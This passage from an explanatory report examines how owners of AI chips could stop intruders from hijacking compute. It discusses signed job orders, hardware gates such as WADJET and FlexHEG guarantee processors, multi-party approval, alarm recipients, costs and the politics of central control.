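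The security key needs a screen because malware on the researcher's computer could send the key a different order to sign. Even with a screen, the researcher has to trust the computer that produced the program, because nobody can tell from a hash what a program does.

Large jobs also stop and restart often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. Few researchers would want to approve every restart by hand at all hours, so the approval server could sign restarts of the same job automatically until the job had used its full allowance.

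### A working gate on a small chip

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) implements such a gate on a small chip with reconfigurable circuits. On such chips, the main processor starts a calculation by sending the accelerator settings, such as where to find the data and where to put the result. The accelerator runs whatever settings it receives, so compromised software can change a setting or resend an old job.

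The gate replaces the processor's direct connection to the accelerator. A separate circuit board encrypts each approved job and gives it a sequence number. The gate holds back the whole job until it has checked every setting, and accepts only a sequence number higher than any it has already used. It then marks the job as used and sends the settings to the accelerator. Checking the whole job first matters because, in a software simulation, a gate that checked one setting at a time ran jobs spliced together from two approved ones.

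On the real chip, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. It added about 10 microseconds to the start of each job.

However, a "job" here is a single multiplication of two grids of numbers. The language model in the test needs 210 of them for one pass, so the delays add up to about 2 milliseconds. A training run on a data-centre GPU involves far more operations, and its owner would probably want to approve the run as a whole. If so, the gate would need another way to check what happened during the run.

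El-Hadedy also assumes that an intruder can't reset the gate, which would erase its key and its record of used jobs. Host-level intruders can often reset a GPU, so a gate for GPUs would need a reset that the host couldn't trigger. The gate shows only that the separate board approved a job, not which person asked for it.

### Trying the three intruders

In the 64-chip example, the account-level intruder has a researcher's password but not the security key. The intruder can prepare an order but can't sign it, so they would get none of the 3,840 chip-hours. The intruder's best remaining option is to alter the researcher's program before the researcher signs the order. The order would then contain the altered program's hash, and every later check would pass. A colleague who reviewed the code might notice the change.

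A host-level intruder can start a job without the scheduler, but the gate would block the job because it has no order. If the owner had set the gate only to record such work, the gate would report 3,840 chip-hours not tied to any order.

This intruder could instead wait for an approved job to start and run other work whenever that job was idle. If the staff's jobs were idle as often as the jobs Lei and colleagues monitored, the intruder could steal about 1,816 chip-hours, or 47% of the original theft. To prevent this, the gate would have to keep checking the work after the job started.

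An intruder with administrator access can write an order but can't sign it as an existing employee. The intruder could instead invent an employee and register a security key in that name. If the approval server accepts new employees from the owner's ordinary management system, the intruder can still take all 3,840 chip-hours. The owner can prevent this by requiring two people to approve each new security key with their own keys, which they store elsewhere.

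| Intruder | Chip-hours the intruder could still take | Main remaining opening |
|---|---|---|
| Account-level | None under the intruder's own orders | Altering a program before the researcher signs for it |
| Host-level | About 1,816 if the gate checks only the start of a job | Running other work during an approved job |
| Administrator-level | All 3,840 if the intruder can register a false employee | Control of the approval server; the host-level route may also be open |

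A blocked job should also raise an alarm, but an intruder on the host might discard the message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips could frequently send an "all OK" signal to show that nobody has tampered with them, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation. The same method would work for blocked jobs. If each of the 64 chips sent a signal every minute, the receiver should get 92,160 a day. Each signal would need a signature and a sequence number, or the intruder could replay old ones. The receiver should also be outside the owner's management systems, so that an intruder with administrator access can't switch it off.

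### The FlexHEG guarantee processor

The most ambitious proposals for a gate on AI chips are flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, which would seal a guarantee processor in with each chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose in *Interim Report* that all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, so that it could block work that broke the rules.

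It could also sign "receipts" for a chip's work and idle time. In the example, the owner would expect idle receipts for 6,144 chip-hours but get them for only 2,304. Petrie and colleagues suggest lifting some limits for a workload that a regulator has signed, and an owner's signature on a job order could work in a similar way.

Petrie and Aarne consider a cheaper version that would modify the network card connecting a server to the rest of the cluster. Owners could add the modified card to existing servers, but it works best for observing jobs that span several servers. A host-level intruder who ran a separate small job on each server might send little data through the card. The card could also read the chip's memory, although Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify those readings.

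A guarantee processor would also need a way to judge what a job was doing. One option is local scanning, in which it examines power use, memory use, traffic between chips and perhaps the programs themselves. The data can stay on the device, so scanning need not expose the developer's secrets. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a language model running locally could review the logs, and that improved scanners could recheck old logs. A recheck might reveal a hijacking months after it began.

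They expect local scanning to make mistakes, and note that a developer might not want to reveal its real work to disprove a false alarm. This is less of a problem for the owner of hijacked chips, who can look at the job. But local scanning, like other workload classifiers, struggles to distinguish stolen training from permitted training because the two look alike.

A stricter option is for the developer to declare every operation, in advance or as it happens. The guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of the calculations to check the declarations. Petrie and Aarne would ideally give this processor about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. They estimate that the declarations would take about 10 kilobytes per second for each chip. The 64 chips would produce about 550 gigabytes in 10 days, which fits on one ordinary drive, but 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte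 every second.

If the signed order specified the permitted operations, a host-level intruder couldn't add other work during a lull without creating a mismatch. Petrie and Aarne say this method still needs significant research.

### Approval by several people

FlexHEG proposals also include approval by several parties. Petrie and Aarne would let a guarantee processor accept new rules only if at least k of n named parties had signed them. An owner could require the same kind of approval for large jobs.

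Suppose three managers have approval keys, and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. If any one manager can approve a job, the chance that a thief steals enough keys to approve one is about 3%. If two must approve it, the chance falls to about 0.03%, provided the thefts are independent, which they won't be if the managers keep their keys in the same place. Requiring all three signatures would be safer still, but work could then stop whenever one manager is on holiday.

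Most of this technology isn't ready. The table shows how Ansari rated the closest mechanisms in April 2026.

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records of accounts and chip-hours | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | Deployable now where users cooperate; near-term where they try to evade it |
| Attestation of workloads on AI chips | Requires research and development |
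| On-chip metering | Requires research and development |
| FlexHEG-based claims about work | Requires research and development |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

Ansari doesn't separately rate local scanning, which combines workload classification with a guarantee processor and so probably won't be ready until both are. He notes that approval by several parties has no prototype, and that designers haven't settled what should happen when one party doesn't respond.

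In 2025, Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work to displace other chips in the most advanced AI development. Modified firmware or add-on parts might take two to four years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

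### Systems already in use

Some large data centres already enforce part of a job order. Google runs its services on Borg, a system that assigns work to machines. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check on every Borg service that helps ensure someone has reviewed and approved production software before it runs. The check is meant to stop a rogue employee from secretly deploying altered code.

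This would block an unapproved cryptocurrency miner, but it is a "deploy-time enforcement check" (Google, 2019), so it doesn't show what a program does after it starts. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization documentation* describes a similar service for customers who run their own programs on Google's cloud.

Google also uses the system to give code an identity (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). The general technique, workload identity, gives each running program its own credentials, which other services use to decide whether to give it data. A miner without the right credentials couldn't read the owner's training data, but mining doesn't require that data. Workload identity shows which program is making a request, but not which person wanted it to run.

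Apple has gone further with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a user's device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says the servers must not give Apple's staff privileged access that would let them bypass the privacy protections. Gruber (2024) quotes Apple as saying that the servers have no remote command line and that code signing prevents them from loading additional code. Willison (2024) highlights Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production version. Users' devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running published software.

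These restrictions would make it hard for an intruder with host-level access to start a mining program. They suit Apple's fixed service but not a research cluster.

*PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. That matters less for hijacking, where Apple would be the victim, unless an intruder stole the keys. A post on Apple's developer forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, mentions reports that the service now also uses Nvidia hardware in Google's data centres, and asks whether the original guarantees still apply.

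### Stolen keys and hijacked programs

Even a complete system of job orders would fail if an intruder obtained the keys needed to approve a job, because the gate would accept the intruder's orders as genuine. Petrie and Aarne list the theft of authorisation keys among the possible attacks on FlexHEGs.

The owner can limit the damage by keeping each order small and notifying the person named on it. If no order can exceed 96 chip-hours, the intruder in the example needs 40 orders to take 3,840. Suppose each order triggers a message to the researcher's phone, and the researcher has a 10% chance of noticing each false order. The chance that all 40 go unnoticed is 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.5%.

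An intruder might not need any keys if an approved program has a bug. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which malicious input overwrites a GPU program's record of which instruction to run next. The intruder can then run the program's existing instructions in a harmful order. The program's file never changes, so a hash taken when it loaded still matches.

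WarpGuard records the path a program takes through its instructions and compares it with a map of permitted paths. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and WarpGuard records one path per warp to keep the logs manageable. It also checks which GPU programs the main program may start at each point, in case an intruder substitutes one approved program for another. It detected a reproduction of the attack on a small Nvidia computer designed for robots and similar devices.

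But WarpGuard relies on the operating system and drivers, so a host-level intruder could interfere with it. It also isn't designed to detect new code that an intruder adds to a GPU's memory.

### Notebooks

Many researchers use notebooks, programs that let them type new code and run it immediately. A job order can contain the hash of the notebook software, but not of code that the researcher hasn't written yet. Approving a notebook therefore means approving almost any code run in it, including code from an intruder who takes over the session.

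A small limit on each order is more practical than asking for a new signature every time the code changes. Researchers might have to sign hundreds of times a day and soon stop reading what they were signing. If each notebook order covers one chip for eight hours, an intruder would have to take over 480 full sessions to steal 3,840 chip-hours. The researcher would also probably notice a session that was already busy.

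### A thief using an approved service

Job orders don't protect against someone who steals access to a service the owner has approved. Suppose the owner runs a customer chatbot on all 64 chips. The operations team has signed the order, the program is the right one, and the gates charge every busy hour correctly. A thief with a customer's access key can still send prompts and get answers.

The chip can't measure the thief's share of the work either. Such services usually process prompts from many customers together, so the same multiplication may contribute to the thief's answer and to 30 answers for legitimate customers. Even a guarantee processor that checked every operation would find only the approved model running normally.

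The evidence has to come from accounts and requests. The program that receives prompts can record which access key sent each one, when, from which network and how much text the model processed. Suppose 100 customers share the legitimate work equally, so that each uses about 92 chip-hours in 10 days. A thief who took 3,840 chip-hours in that time through one customer's key would raise that customer's use to nearly 43 times its normal level. If the thief spread the same use equally across all 100 customers' keys, each customer's use would rise by only 42%, which could be mistaken for normal growth.

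Reading the prompts might reveal more, but it would expose honest customers' secrets. The owner could first check the times, amounts and networks of use, then ask the customer about anything odd before reading any prompts.

Some services are designed to make this kind of tracing difficult. Trail of Bits praises Private Cloud Compute for its "non-targetability", meaning that an attacker shouldn't be able to single out a particular user. The same protection could make a thief's requests harder to trace.

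The owner can also make access keys harder to steal. Customers' requests often come from their own servers, where nobody is present to press a button, so each server could instead sign its requests with a key in its own secure hardware. A thief who copied the server's files couldn't use that key elsewhere, but one who controlled the server could still send requests through it.

Chip counters are still useful for checking the request records. If those records account for 9,216 chip-hours but the chips were busy for 13,056, someone may be reaching the model without going through the program that checks access keys.

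### Who should receive the alarm

An alarm about an unauthorised job could go to the owner, the cloud provider, the chip maker or a regulator.

| Recipient | What they can interpret | Privacy cost | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whether anyone approved the job | Low for the company, but staff lose some privacy | Stop the job, close the account or disconnect the server |
| Cloud provider | Unusual account activity and patterns across customers | The provider learns more about customers' work | Suspend the account or refuse more chips |
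| Chip maker | Failed attestation and flaws that affect many owners | A supplier learns about its customers' business | Fix firmware or withdraw certificates |
| Regulator | Conflicts with licences or declared work | A government may learn trade secrets | Investigate and warn other owners |

The alarm should usually go to the owner first, because only the owner can ask a researcher whether a job was theirs and stop it without disturbing the rest. An intruder with administrator access may read the owner's email and delete the alarm, so a copy should also go to a named person's phone and to an outside monitor.

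For rented chips, the cloud provider is a good outside monitor because it already has the account records and can suspend accounts or restrict access to chips. Ansari reports that providers widely use these powers. A provider still can't tell whether a customer's unusual job is theft or a new project, so it has to ask the customer.

Chip makers are less suitable recipients for job alarms. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip makers might want to monitor their chips for their own reasons, such as catching customers who use gaming GPUs in data centres in breach of Nvidia's terms. An owner might therefore hesitate to send them alarms. But a chip maker does need to know about a suspected flaw in its gate, because other owners could have the same problem.

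Regulators might receive some alarms indirectly. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Chip Security Act as introduced in May 2025 would have required exporters to report credible evidence of "unauthorized use". A regulator could spot a campaign against many owners, but it knows too little about each owner's jobs to investigate every alarm, and it can't act as fast as someone on site.

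Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping detailed logs on the owner's premises and exporting them only after an incident. Regulators could also receive them after a delay, once the information was less commercially sensitive. In the example, the first report might include only the total of 3,840 chip-hours that had no valid order, which would reveal nothing about the staff's research.

### Cost, secrecy and control

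Guarantee processors would make AI chips more expensive. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a 1–2% increase in data-centre costs would be a significant burden in typical cases, or a 5% increase if regulations required the hardware. At $30,000 per chip, 2% of the price of 64 chips is $38,400, more than twice the roughly $15,700 it would cost to rent the stolen time in the example. But if the theft continued at the same rate for 14 months, as the Ray campaign may have, the stolen time would be worth about $670,000.

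These percentages are targets, and the actual figures could be higher. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much a chip would slow down if all its data passed through a guarantee processor. CSIS says major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years.

An owner can get some of the benefit without new chips. Security keys and a separate approval server would stop most intruders who have only a password, even if ordinary software blocked unapproved jobs. New hardware matters mainly against intruders who control the host.

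The second objection is that a processor with access to everything entering a chip could expose trade secrets. Petrie and colleagues reply that their design would never "phone home" without the owner's permission, and that the owner could review what it sent. Outsiders could check this because the design would be open source. Ansari, however, argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. This tension is greatest when an owner has to convince a suspicious government, but an owner looking for hijackers can keep all the evidence in-house except the copy of each alarm.

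Objections about central control are harder to answer. If someone other than the owner writes the rules, a gate that can block an intruder's job can also block the owner's. CSIS compares chip security requirements to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption devices to which the government would hold keys. The plan damaged trust in American technology and helped foreign competitors. CSIS also notes that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. CSIS would rather make cloud providers responsible for checking their customers and high-risk work.

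Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve new rules, and letting owners return permanently to a minimal set. However, Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a security flaw in the minimal set could not be fixed without the users' cooperation. Ansari thinks the political objections "cannot be resolved through better engineering alone".

The owner can hold all the approval keys, so protection against hijacking doesn't require central control. A foreign buyer would still have to trust that no later update could transfer the power of approval to someone else.

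The gate could itself become a target, because an intruder who took over a guarantee processor would have extensive access to the chip. Petrie and colleagues recommend a very simple processor, thorough testing and regular updates. An owner concerned only about hijacking could also choose a gate with less access, such as El-Hadedy's, which handles the settings that start a job but not the data in the accelerator's memory.
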